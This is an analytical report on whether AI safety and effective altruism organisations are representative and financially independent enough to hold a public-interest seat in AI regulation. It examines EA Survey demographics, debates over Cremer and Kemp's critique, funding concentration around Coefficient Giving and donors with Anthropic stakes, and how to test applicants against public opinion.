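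The fullest figures on the field's social base come from the EA Survey, a questionnaire for people involved in effective altruism. The movement largely collects this data itself. Rethink Priorities, a research group that advises the movement's organisations and funders, runs the survey. In its funding appeal, *2024 version of the ea survey*, the group said that the EA Infrastructure Fund, one of the movement's funds, had already covered half the cost.

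In December 2024, Sleegers and Moss (*Please Take the EA Survey 2024*) invited anyone who identified with effective altruism, however loosely, to take the survey through an open link. They encouraged people to share the link and offered one randomly chosen respondent $1,000 to give to charity. In all, 2,078 people responded, about 40% fewer than in 2022.

These people chose to take the survey, so they may differ from the rest of the movement. In the 2022 edition, about half reached the survey through the movement's online forum or through 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, and deeply involved people are more likely to respond than casual ones. Pollsters usually correct for this by giving more weight to underrepresented groups, but they can't do that here because nobody knows the movement's true make-up. The survey's margin of error puts the share of men between 66.7% and 70.9%,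 but that range accounts for chance, not self-selection.

Of the respondents, 68.8% were men and 26.3% women. Three quarters were white, 70% placed themselves on the left or centre-left, and the average age was 32.4. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, still used these figures in September 2026 and remarked that such a profile makes the movement easy to caricature as elitist. (The article credits the survey to the Effective Altruism Forum, but the forum only hosted the results.) The share of men has changed little since 2018, although there are more women among recent members than among early ones.

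The table compares the respondents with several populations. The population figures come from the 2020 American census, the 2021 census of England and Wales, Gallup's polls on ideology and diet, the Pew Research Center's work on religion and the World Bank's country groups.

| Group | Share of respondents | Share of comparison population | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.8% | 49.1% (United States) | 1.4 |
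| Women | 26.3% | 50.9% (United States) | 0.5 |
| White | 75% | 57.8% (United States, excluding Hispanic people) | 1.3 |
| White | 75% | 81.7% (England and Wales) | 0.9 |
| Left or centre-left | 70% | about 25% (Americans who call themselves liberal) | 2.8 |
| Right or centre-right | 4.5% | about 37% (Americans who call themselves conservative) | 0.1 |
| Not religious (2019 survey) | 86% | about 29% (United States) | 3.0 |
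| Vegetarian or vegan | 45.8% | about 5% (United States) | 9 |
| Living in a low- or middle-income country | about 7% | more than 80% (world) | under 0.1 |

The American ratios are rough, because only about a third of respondents live in the United States. The choice of population matters for race, since the respondents are whiter than the US population but slightly less white than that of England and Wales. Elsey and Moss note in *EA Survey 2024* that the survey's racial categories are mainly American and may not suit other countries. They also warn that a racial gap may reflect some other trait, such as income or education, that is common in the movement and associated with race. An organisation that hires only graduates of famous universities may therefore find that advertising more widely among those graduates hardly changes its ratios.

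The largest gaps in the table concern belief and nationality. People who have given up meat are over-represented by a factor of about nine, compared with 1.4 for men. Diet has no obvious bearing on AI, though it does suggest that many members will follow a moral argument even when it leads them far from common habits. The figure for religion comes from the 2019 survey, published by Rethink Charity, because the 2024 questionnaire left the question out for lack of space. Religion may matter more than diet, because religious traditions include many teachings about the purpose of human life and whether anyone should try to redesign human beings.

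Class is harder to measure, and the 2024 questionnaire did not ask about income. Almost 30% of respondents who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25, and almost 80% had attended one of the top 200. In an earlier edition, only 12% of American respondents and 24% of those in continental Europe were the first in their family to go to university. One of the researchers behind the survey has said that members seem to come from strikingly well-off backgrounds.

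### From a movement to one organisation's staff

None of this describes a particular applicant's staff. Only 28.7% of respondents said that full-time work on a cause was their main way of doing good, and those causes include malaria and farm animals as well as AI. Many catastrophic-risk organisations also hire people who have never thought of themselves as effective altruists. Even if an applicant had picked its 20 staff at random from the respondents, it would be unremarkable for anywhere from 10 to 18 of them to be men. An authority can use the survey to decide what to ask an applicant, but it needs other evidence for the answers.

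The people who run organisations probably differ from the movement as a whole. Among deeply engaged respondents, 42.4% worked full time on a cause, compared with 11.7% of the others. Leaders may also be more geographically concentrated than the wider movement. Elsey and Moss found that most respondents live outside the movement's main hubs, with only 6.7% in London and 5.7% in the San Francisco Bay Area. But 72% of those in Oxford put themselves in the highest category of engagement, as did about half of those in London and Washington.

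Comparable figures for AI safety staff are hard to find, so an authority will usually have to ask the applicant. Answering takes little work. Animal Charity Evaluators' *2024 Staff Diversity Survey Results* describes how this small group, which assesses animal charities, invited its 17 staff and 10 board members to answer questions about themselves. Fifteen staff replied, but only four board members did. With a result like that, the authority would know least about the people with the most formal power, so it should make the board's answers a condition of the application. Percentages mean little in a group this small, and a list of backgrounds, without names, would be more useful. It should cover nationality, education and previous employers, and parents' occupations if people are willing to give them.

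### Values and demographics

Cremer and Kemp make two claims that readers often confuse. The first is that people in the field differ from humanity as a whole in income, class, age, ethnicity, gender, nationality, religion and profession, and that analytic moral philosophers dominate at the top. The second is that few people anywhere hold all three of the field's founding ideas (transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism), which Cremer and Kemp together call techno-utopian.

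Either claim could be true without the other. An organisation could hire from every continent but choose only total utilitarians, while a staff of young men from Oxford might hold ordinary moral views. Wider recruitment would do little for the first organisation, which would need to state its moral assumptions openly and let people who don't share them judge its recommendations.

The evidence for the claim about values is limited. The survey in which few people accepted consequentialism covered only philosophers. Cremer and Kemp also cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of them men, but it doesn't show how many other people would agree with them. They concede that nobody knows how many people would accept transhumanist ideas if asked. The studies they cite on whether it is good to add happy people to the future found that the public's answers varied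 with the context and the wording.

Still, their conclusion is probably right, because it concerns people who hold all three views. If a quarter of the world accepted each view, and accepting one made nobody more likely to accept another, only one person in 64 would hold all three. In reality the views attract the same people, so the true share would be higher, but it could hardly be a majority unless each view were popular on its own.

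Unusual values may also change an organisation's advice. Cremer and Kemp noticed that writers in the field were willing to consider stopping dangerous biological experiments but seldom considered stopping AI research. They suspected this was because advanced AI, unlike risky biology, is central to the future these writers hope for. They first circulated the paper in 2021, and campaigns such as PauseAI show that the pattern no longer holds across the field. The comparison is still a good test for a single applicant. If an applicant would ban one dangerous technology but only manage another, the authority should ask why.

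### Replies from the Effective Altruism Forum

People argued about the paper at length on the movement's main discussion site. One critic brought up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The critic pointed out that IPCC authors are also disproportionately white, male, Western and highly educated, and that they care more about the environment than the median voter does. The critic asked whether Cremer and Kemp would replace them with a random sample of citizens who knew no climate science.

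Others answered that the IPCC draws hundreds of authors from around the world, includes governments and works by consensus. The critic then conceded that the case was less clear-cut, but maintained that white men still had a disproportionate influence on its reports. Cremer replied that the paper had never proposed getting rid of experts, and that many countries hold citizens' assemblies on climate without intending to replace the IPCC.

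The comparison with the IPCC shows that an unrepresentative group can do trustworthy scientific work. This supports the case for a model evaluator, whose main product is also a set of findings, but it supports an advocate's case much less. The IPCC sets out options without choosing between them, and governments approve the summaries of its reports line by line. The holder of a public-interest seat would help choose, and no assembly of governments would review the holder's positions first.

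A second reply was that minorities are sometimes right. A few centuries ago most people held abhorrent views about women, animals and people of other races, and the critic asked whether reformers such as Jeremy Bentham and the Quaker abolitionist Benjamin Lay should have kept quiet. Other readers pointed out that most minority opinions are wrong, and that a small group which disagrees with nearly everyone should study how similar groups have gone wrong. Cremer and Kemp can accept much of this. They write that representativeness doesn't affect whether a moral view is correct, and object only to relying on a single uncommon view when nobody can be sure which view is correct. Lay is a better precedent for advocacy than for a seat, because he had to persuade people who were free to ignore him, whereas an organisation with a seat can take part in a decision before it has persuaded anyone.

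Many moral outlooks oppose extinction, as Cremer and Kemp acknowledge. They cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it would cause, not because it would prevent billions of future people from being born. A utilitarian and Finneron-Burns could both support safety tests for AI, but they might disagree about a measure that placed heavy burdens on living people to make extinction very slightly less likely. Agreement about the danger therefore supports an organisation's choice of subject more than its choice of remedies. An authority can check how far this agreement goes by asking whether each of the applicant's proposals would still make sense to someone who cared only about people now alive.

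One reader defended the field's unrepresentative membership as a form of specialisation. People with different moral views care about different things, and each view may do best if its followers concentrate on what matters most to them. On this view, everyone gains when longtermists study extinction and others work on schools or hospitals, so an unrepresentative field is nothing to regret. Another reader answered that the arrangement fails once a speciality produces policies that affect everybody, such as worldwide surveillance. The first reader mostly agreed, but thought that ordinary policymaking would bring in other interests before any such policy took effect. That may be true of a legislature, but it seems less likely in closed negotiations between a regulator, a company and one outside group.

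### Shared blind spots

Cremer and Kemp also argue that homogeneous groups make worse judgements. They rely on Lu Hong and Scott Page, who used a mathematical model and computer simulations to argue that a diverse group of problem-solvers can outperform a less diverse group of individually better ones. The best performers tend to search for solutions in similar ways, so they get stuck in the same places. The political theorist Hélène Landemore extended this into a case for democracy, arguing that many varied minds should on average choose better than a wise few.

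A related identity of Page's makes the mechanism easy to see:

squared error of the group's average = average squared error of its members − average squared distance of their guesses from the group's average.

Suppose two teams of three evaluators estimate how many months it will be until AI models can do some dangerous task, and the answer turns out to be 10. The members of a like-minded team guess 14, 15 and 16, so the team's average is 15 and its squared error is 25. The members of a mixed team guess 4, 11 and 18. Their individual guesses are worse, with an average squared error of about 34 compared with 26 for the like-minded team, but their errors largely cancel, so the team's average is 11 and its squared error is only 1.

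The benefit of diversity comes from members making different mistakes, which a difference in sex or nationality doesn't guarantee. Six people from six countries who trained at the same institute may all overlook the same thing. The mathematician Abigail Thompson has argued that people read far more into Hong and Page's theorem than it can support. On the forum, the critic who raised the IPCC also objected that voters can share a bias, in which case adding more voters doesn't cancel it out. The problem-solvers in Hong and Page's model all want the same result, so the model is relevant to how likely an accident is, but not to how much delay in new medicines people should accept to prevent one.

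Cremer later defended the argument in comments posted as CarlaZoeC. She wrote that anyone who dismisses decentralised reasoning should first answer Landemore, Hong and Page in their own terms. She added that outsiders are entitled to demand an account of who holds influence in the movement and why, because its ambition is "to do risk analysis for all of us". That second point seems right whether or not the mathematics holds.

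For an authority, the diversity that matters is that of everyone in the meeting. People who have spent years imagining how an AI system might deceive its makers could all think alike and still add a good deal to a meeting of civil servants and company lawyers. But if they are the only outsiders, nobody else is there to notice what they miss.

### Groups that resemble their constituents

Research by the political scientist Dara Strolovitch, published in *Affirmative Advocacy* (2007), gives a reason for caution about offering the seat to a group founded by and for ordinary people. She surveyed 286 national organisations in the United States that speak for women, racial minorities or poor people, and interviewed officers from some of them. She compared how hard they worked on issues that affect different parts of their constituency. For a women's organisation, violence against women could affect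 most constituents, while affirmative action in universities could affect mainly the better-off and welfare reform mainly the poor.

Strolovitch found that these organisations worked hard on the concerns of their better-off members and did much less about issues that affected their worst-off members. The better-off members' concerns would have come last if the organisations had set priorities by how many members an issue affected or by how much those members needed help. Officers tended to describe those concerns as important to everyone, and the issues affecting the worst-off as narrow or as somebody else's job. Most officers sincerely wanted to help their worst-off members.

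Her study covers groups with a defined and disadvantaged constituency, so it applies to catastrophic-risk organisations only by analogy. But if a women's organisation can mistake the concerns of its graduate members for those of women in general, an organisation that speaks of humanity has far more room to make the same mistake. An authority should therefore not rely on a good headcount alone. It should also ask for a list of the issues the applicant has spent its time on, and find out who would have gained from each.

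### When likeness matters

Whether staff resemble the public, which Pitkin calls descriptive representation, matters least when an organisation such as METR reports a measurement that others can repeat. Even then, the backgrounds of its staff may influence which AI abilities it measures.

Likeness matters much more when a seat-holder must weigh one harm against another for people who have not yet made up their minds. Jane Mansbridge argued in 1999 that representatives who share people's experience are especially useful when interests are "uncrystallised", meaning that an issue is too new for the public to have settled demands. This is true of much of AI policy. A seat-holder will face questions that nobody foresaw when it applied, and when it has no time to consult anyone, it will have to guess how a decision would affect other people. The less its members know about other people's lives,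 the worse those guesses are likely to be.

Which traits matter depends on the decision. Nationality matters when deciding whether to approve a safeguard that protects users in rich countries but leaves others exposed. Class matters when deciding how much unemployment to risk for faster research, and religion when deciding whether the future should contain people much like us. An authority could therefore give a narrowly recruited organisation a seat limited to testing and reporting. If the seat also involves deciding which risks are acceptable, the organisation should first include people from different backgrounds in the small group that sets its position, not just on its staff.

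## Tracing the money and testing independence

An organisation with staff from thirty countries could still depend on one wealthy couple for most of its budget. An authority therefore has to examine an applicant's funding separately from its people. Evidence about funding is usually better than evidence about people, because tax law makes much of it public.

### Following a grant back to its donor

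American charities file a yearly tax return, Form 990. The public copy shows their income, spending and assets but usually leaves out donors' names. Private foundations, however, must list the grants they pay. An investigator can therefore take the applicant's income from its own return, then search foundations' returns and funders' databases for its name. This search will still miss some grants. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of who pays for AI safety work, relies on Coefficient Giving's public list of grants, and its author admits to not knowing how much the funder gave in unpublished grants.

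One year's return can be badly misleading, because a large grant often arrives in one year and lasts for several. Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how to keep control of AI systems that try to subvert it, had revenue of $10 million in 2023 and $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an unsigned newsletter article from 2026. Redwood spent $2.9 million in 2024 and had assets of $6.5 million, enough for about two years at that rate, and in November 2025 Coefficient gave it $36 million. An authority should therefore average an applicant's income over several years. It should also ask how long the applicant could keep working if its largest donor stopped paying, because an organisation with two years of reserves can risk annoying a donor.

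Many donors give through intermediaries that pass the money on, so the name on the cheque may not be the name that matters. The calculation is:

donor's full share = share given directly + (each intermediary's share × the donor's share of that intermediary's income).

Suppose an applicant gets 30% of its income from Good Ventures, 40% from a fund that gets half its own money from Good Ventures, and 30% from members. The accounts show Good Ventures at 30%, but its full share is 30% + (40% × 50%) = 50%. Real funding could easily overlap in this way. Lightcone Commons, a fund that opened in 2026, draws on money from Dustin Moskovitz and from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund. An applicant with grants from Coefficient and from both of these funds would seem to have three sources, but most of the money would come from Moskovitz and Tallinn.

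Anyone adding up a field's total funding has to trace transfers between funders to avoid counting the same money twice. If a donor gives $10 million to a fund that passes on $8 million, the two sets of grants add up to $18 million, but only $10 million came from the donor.

It also matters who chose the grant. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a conversation with Cari Tuna, reports that Good Ventures has no staff of its own and so relies on Coefficient Giving's. Coefficient also advises more than 20 individual donors who give large sums to AI safety, according to its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). An applicant could truthfully list several of these donors as separate sources even if the same few advisers had recommended it to all of them. The authority should ask for the names of the advisers as well as the donors.

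### Coefficient Giving's share of the field

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture and a critic of these organisations, has tracked the field's funding for years. Techdirt's *2023*, a review of that year's alarm about AI, put the total since 2014 at half a billion dollars. Fortune (2025) reported that by November 2025 Weiss-Blatt was tracing more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors, and that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, was citing this research to argue that public distrust of AI was manufactured. In an October 2026 map, Weiss-Blatt put the total at $2.879 billion and attributed $2.034 billion of it, about 71%, to Coefficient.

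Economists measure how concentrated a market is by squaring each firm's share and adding up the squares. The result is 1 if a single firm has the whole market and close to 0 if thousands of small firms divide it. The same calculation can measure how concentrated an organisation's funding is among its donors, and the largest donor's share is enough to put bounds on the result.

- Coefficient's share is 2.034 ÷ 2.879 = 0.7065, and its square is 0.499.
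- If very many small donors gave the remaining 0.2935, their squares add almost nothing, and the sum is about 0.50.
- If one other donor gave all of the remainder, its square adds 0.086, and the sum is about 0.59.

The true concentration score must be between 0.50 and 0.59. The field is therefore at least as concentrated as one with two equal donors, which would score 0.50. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market counted as highly concentrated if it scored above 0.18.

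The dollar total is less reliable than this arithmetic makes it look, because it mixes past grants, transfers between organisations and projections of future giving. An investigator has to correct for these, and the corrections could move Coefficient's share substantially in either direction. To use invented figures, if $400 million of the money credited to others had originally come from Coefficient, removing the duplicate would raise Coefficient's share to 82%. If instead $500 million of Coefficient's own figure were grants it had not yet made, its share of past giving would fall to 64%.

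Counting a single year avoids some of the trouble. The table uses the bulletin's figures, many of which are its author's best guesses. It leaves out two small funds for which the bulletin gives only one figure each, and it still counts a little money twice.

| Funder | 2025 | Share | Expected in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400m | 74% | $1,000m | 56% |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors | $60m | 11% | $350m | 20% |
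| OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | 0% | $250m | 14% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | 6% | $30m | 2% |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30m | 6% | $100m | 6% |
| Others | $16m | 3% | $50m | 3% |

For 2025 the sum of squares is 0.57, within the range implied by Weiss-Blatt's map. The two counts therefore agree fairly well on how concentrated the field is, despite their different methods and very different totals. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* gives a much lower share, 30 to 40%, based on $336 million from Coefficient since 2017. That total cannot be right, because Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $351 million in 2025 alone. The funder committed about as much again in August 2026.

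For 2026 the sum falls to 0.38, partly because the donors now include the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth depends on a company that the seat-holder would help to oversee. Without the foundation, Coefficient's share would be 65%. Having more donors makes a watchdog less dependent on any one of them, but it doesn't help much if the new donors own the companies being watched.

None of these shares describes a particular applicant. An organisation in this field may get anywhere from none to nearly all of its funding from Coefficient. The field-wide figure is mainly a reason to ask applicants who funds them, and to bear in mind that rivals for the seat may share a funder.

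### What the $5.9 billion counts

A larger figure has circulated more widely. *The $43 Billion Machine*, from the conservative American advocacy group Bull Moose Project, says a small network of donors has already "deployed" $5.9 billion. Readers could easily take this as another estimate of AI safety spending, twice the size of Weiss-Blatt's.

Of the $5.9 billion, $3.9 billion consists of grants by Coefficient, apparently for every cause it supports. In March 2026, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported that a pledge of $37.8 billion was nearly ten times what Coefficient had given away in its entire history. That puts Coefficient's total at roughly $4 billion, so the $3.9 billion must include grants for malaria nets and farm animal welfare. The rest of the $5.9 billion includes giving by other rich donors, among them Reid Hoffman, Reed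 Hastings and Sam Bankman-Fried, who also gave to many causes besides AI.

In the group's press release, *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report*, Buzzetti describes $6 billion as spent "in support of Democrats and left-wing causes", but the report itself puts political giving at just over $611 million, about a tenth as much. The $43 billion in the report's title comes from adding the $5.9 billion to pledges that Anthropic's founders have not yet paid. Bull Moose measured what a set of people gave to any cause, whereas Weiss-Blatt tried to measure what one field received. An authority that wants to know who funds AI safety should therefore use Weiss-Blatt's figure, with the corrections above, rather than Bull Moose's.

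### Donors whose wealth depends on AI companies

The field's main donors have ties to the companies under oversight. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Moskovitz and Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Tallinn led Anthropic's $124 million funding round in May 2021 and attends its board meetings as an observer. A field with concentrated funding could still be independent of industry if its main donor had made a fortune in an unrelated business, such as shipping.

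The current value of Moskovitz's stake is uncertain. In a post on X, Bass (2026), a hostile critic, valued Good Ventures' Anthropic stock at more than $7.7 billion, up from $500 million early in 2025. Nobody seems to have confirmed the larger figure. If it is roughly right, the stock is worth more than seven years of Coefficient's AI grants at the 2026 rate. Moskovitz and Tuna can't spend a charitable foundation's shares on themselves, so their interest in the stock isn't simply private greed. But if Anthropic failed, the foundation could give away much less, which would affect its grantees.

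The evaluator METR told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Bass's conclusion that METR is on Anthropic's payroll doesn't follow. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* lists the Pew Charitable Trusts among METR's current donors. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, does accept money from large AI companies. Funding rules differ so much between neighbouring organisations that an authority can't tell from a diagram of the field whether one is independent.

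METR also depends on the companies for access, since they voluntarily let it test unreleased models and could stop. A public-interest seat would reduce this dependence if it came with a legal right to information, as it would under tripartism.

Much more money may be coming. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Forbes estimated that each holds about 1.8% of the company, so the pledge is worth

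7 × 0.018 × 0.80 × the company's value,

or about a tenth of Anthropic. At the $380 billion valuation of February 2026, this gives the $37.8 billion that everyone quotes, give or take rounding. Fortune (2026) reported a valuation of $965 billion in June. At that price, the same pledge would come to about $97 billion, if the founders' stakes had not shrunk. In November, the company's shares began trading at a value of around $1.5 trillion, which would make it roughly $150 billion. Nobody has to pay any of this by a given date, and the founders haven't named the recipients.

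*Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports one estimate that the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, reckoned that if donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give about $40 billion annually. Coefficient is already encouraging its grantees to expand so that they can use new money when it comes. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is therefore coming to depend on their share prices. This argument fits the field's future growth better than its past, since Moskovitz's original fortune came from Facebook.

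Such a tie weakens the protection a seat should provide. In Ayres and Braithwaite's model, a company has to spend money to bring a seat-holder round to its view. A group whose donors gain when the company gains may already partly share that view, so the company would need to spend less to persuade it. Anthropic has recognised a version of this problem, and its February 2026 safety policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on that policy, has noted that Anthropic's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient, and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

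### The charge that the movement cannot restrain the industry

Two articles in November 2026 drew general conclusions from these ties. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruists are now so entangled with AI companies, and so willing to let AI take charge of the future, that humanists should lead instead. Jacob Davis, in Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), argues that the movement mostly supports its own members. Coefficient granted roughly $840 million in 2025, of which Davis counts nearly $490 million for long-term and existential risks and about $150 million for global health and development. He argues that much of the money for long-term and existential risks pays for conferences, think tanks and fellowships that keep a small community employed.

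Davis adds that AI safety no longer meets the movement's own test of neglectedness, given what investors will pay for Anthropic. But those investors are mostly paying for AI products, and their money doesn't provide outside scrutiny of those products. A better point is that methods for making models follow human wishes have also made them more useful and so more profitable, so a safety grant can help the industry even when the grantee never thinks about a share price.

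Still, funding ties alone don't show that the movement *cannot* restrain the industry. Tallinn's stated funding priorities include speed limits on AI development, veto committees and off-switches, several of which could cost an Anthropic shareholder a great deal. People sometimes act against their investments. An authority needs to examine the conduct of the organisations they fund to know whether those organisations would also act against those investments.

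### The funder's replies and its rules

Coefficient has conceded part of the criticism. In its 2025 appeal for more funders, it called itself and Good Ventures "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy and asked others to correct its blind spots. It also said that many of its leading grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source. A grantee that sets that limit at half can accept one more dollar from Good Ventures for each dollar it raises elsewhere. GiveWell, which recommends charities and developed alongside Coefficient, has a stricter limit, capping support from Coefficient and Good Ventures at 20% of its operating expenses. The cap doesn't remove every tie, since Tuna sits on GiveWell's board and GiveWell's chief executive sits on Coefficient's.

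Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and doesn't have the same personal stake in the rivalry between the AI companies. He argued that philanthropy has a natural role in AI safety because governments move slowly and companies shouldn't regulate themselves. The last point is hard to dispute and supports having outside watchdogs, but an authority can't use it to judge which of them are independent.

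Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires anyone who investigates a grant to keep a list of relevant relationships, including relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and mentors, and to update it at least once a year. The legal team decides how to handle a conflict. It may tell the others who approve the grant, bring in an independent reviewer or take the investigator off the grant. Staff may not trade in companies on a restricted list.

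These rules are a sensible guard against staff steering money to friends. But the public summary concerns personal conflicts and doesn't mention the investments of Good Ventures or its founders. Its safeguards also don't seem designed for a conflict that everyone in the organisation shares. If the main partner's capital rises with Anthropic's shares, replacing one investigator with another wouldn't remove that conflict.

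### Whether money changes positions

There is good evidence that people in the field worry about what funders think. When Cremer and Kemp circulated *Democratising Risk*, senior colleagues told them privately that criticising the movement's central figures could lose them and their institutions future grants. Cremer and Kemp said they did not know whether the fear was justified. Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, writes in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026) that he has sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" Lewars acknowledges that he has an interest in more funders setting up, but his account is believable. Such fear can silence people even if the funder would never have punished them.

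A funder may influence the field more by deciding which organisations exist than by pressing them to change their views. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing her group funding in order to serve Anthropic's interests. Coefficient might equally think that protest doesn't work, and a refusal alone wouldn't show which motive it had. Either way, groups that want to halt AI development have to find other money, while groups that want to test AI can grow. Coefficient says openly that its job includes helping to create organisations it thinks should exist but don't. A typical Coefficient grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator.

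Political fit also affects which groups get funded. Coefficient has said that some conservative groups might do helpful work on AI policy but may not suit Good Ventures. A participant in the forum thread *lukeprog's quick takes* declined to criticise that choice, but argued that a funder so important to a field should be very open about what it won't support, so that others can adjust. As a result of this selection, applicants for a public-interest seat may be more politically alike than the people who worry about AI.

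In *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019), the political scientist Megan Ming Francis argues that a donor redirected the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the American civil rights organisation. In its early decades, the NAACP's priority was the fight against lynching and mob violence. In the 1920s the Garland Fund, a left-wing foundation run largely by white radicals, offered it money and encouraged a shift towards education. Francis calls the result movement capture. The fund supported the NAACP's cause, but it had influence because the NAACP needed its money. The legal historian John Fabian Witt has disputed this reading in an exchange with Francis, pointing out that the NAACP's leaders also influenced the fund and that the campaign against segregated schools was partly their own strategy. So an investigator who finds that an organisation changed course after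 a grant should check who first proposed the change.

Some groups in the AI field have acted against a donor's apparent interest. SaferAI, which scores AI companies on safety, gets most of its money from Tallinn, yet it has lowered Anthropic's score three times, from 2.2 out of 5 to the equivalent of 1.7. Anthropic still ranks first, and an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, published Elmore's accusation and warned of groupthink among Coefficient's grantees. These cases show that grantees don't always protect their donors, but they aren't evidence of what other grantees decided not to publish.

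An authority can test an applicant the same way. It should list the applicant's main donors and what they own, then look for times the applicant backed something that would lower the value of those holdings. Support for regulation in general isn't enough, because strict rules may hurt small competitors more than a company that can afford to comply. A public finding against Anthropic in particular would count for more, as would support for a halt that included Anthropic's most profitable work. The authority should look harder at an organisation with ties to Anthropic that criticises only OpenAI.

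### Private giving as public power

Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, would object to the arrangement even if every donor behaved perfectly. In *Just Giving* (2018), he argues that a large foundation exercises power and that a democracy should ask what justifies it. A foundation has no customers or voters who can abandon it when it does badly, and the people who see its mistakes most clearly are often hoping for its next grant. Taxpayers also share the cost. If tax relief is worth 35 cents in the dollar, a $100 million gift costs the donor $65 million and the treasury $35 million, but the donor decides where all of it goes.

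Reich doesn't want to abolish foundations, and he sets out the best case for them himself. Governments tend to pay for what majorities want. Foundations can pay for what a minority values, so the state doesn't have sole control over what counts as a public good. And because they don't need to please voters or shareholders, they can support slow and risky experiments. Berger defended Coefficient in a similar way when he told Smith that philanthropy suits "non-majoritarian" causes, which have a strong ethical argument behind them but may never win half the vote. Coefficient's early grants for AI safety are a fair example. They funded work on a subject that most people then found strange and that governments now take seriously.

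This is a good reason to let Coefficient fund whatever research and advocacy it likes, but a weaker one for giving one of its grantees a public-interest seat. If a cause needs philanthropy because most voters won't support it, its advocates can hardly claim the seat on the ground that they speak for most voters. Pluralism also requires several independent donors, and in 2025 one funder supplied about three quarters of this field's money. AI safety is small within society as a whole, and Coefficient estimates that climate philanthropy in 2023 was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024. A defender could argue that pluralism should be judged at that scale, but the climate donors won't take part when the regulator negotiates with an AI company.

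More funders would help, but they would also bring a danger that Lewars takes seriously. If several funders can each act alone, a harmful project needs to persuade only the most optimistic of them. Suppose each funder has a 5% chance of mistaking such a project for a good one, independently of the others. With one funder the project gets money 5% of the time, and with 15 it does so 54% of the time. Lewars replies that a few large funders who share their assessments would avoid most of this risk, while a lone funder has no peer to talk it out of a mistake. Having more funders also makes it more likely that a watchdog gets money. If each funder has a 50% chance of turning down an awkward but useful critic, again independently, five funders would all turn it down only about 3% of the time.

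### The same test for industry-backed groups

Many attacks on the field's donors come from groups with interests of their own. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* points out that the Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, which President Trump's former chief of staff oversees. When the New York Post reported Bull Moose's figures, it quoted the head of Build American AI without saying who funds that organisation.

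Build American AI is the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future, a political committee that raised $125 million in 2025. The committee's contributors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman and the AI company Perplexity. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group opposed to the big technology companies, accused Build American AI of paying social media personalities to promote its views without disclosing the funding behind the adverts. The donors' financial interest is clear without tracing regrants or estimating a foundation's portfolio, because several of them run or own companies that a regulator would oversee and would gain directly from lighter rules.

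Company money also funds the side that wants more regulation. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety and transparency, had more than $50 million in cash in April 2026. Its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, which had given $20 million, and election law doesn't require the group to name its other donors. If the seat involved overseeing Anthropic, this gift would count against Public First Action just as Brockman's would count against Leading the Future in a case about OpenAI. Whether a group wants more regulation or less makes no difference.

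As with any safety organisation, the authority should ask Innovation Council Action, another industry-backed group, to disclose its donors' names, their holdings in AI companies and the advisers who arranged the gifts. A group that refused could still campaign and give evidence, but the authority could not check whom it would be working for if it held the seat.

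## Comparing their positions with public opinion

An organisation with one wealthy donor and staff drawn from a narrow group may still want what most people want. An authority can check this by comparing the organisation's positions with opinion polls on each issue. A general finding that people worry about AI is not enough, because people who share a worry often disagree about the remedy.

The authority should start with what the applicant has asked for in its evidence to legislators and its draft bills, since hardly anyone disagrees with a mission statement. For each proposal, it should look for a poll question that describes the same measure and its main cost, and record how many people were for, against and unsure. Suppose an applicant has made ten proposals, pollsters have asked about six of them, and majorities support five. The applicant agrees with the public on 83% of the proposals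 polled, but the figure for all ten could be anywhere from 50% to 90%, because nobody knows what people think of the other four. Those four are probably the more technical proposals, and a seat-holder would spend much of its time on similar matters.

### Worry, priority and support for a law

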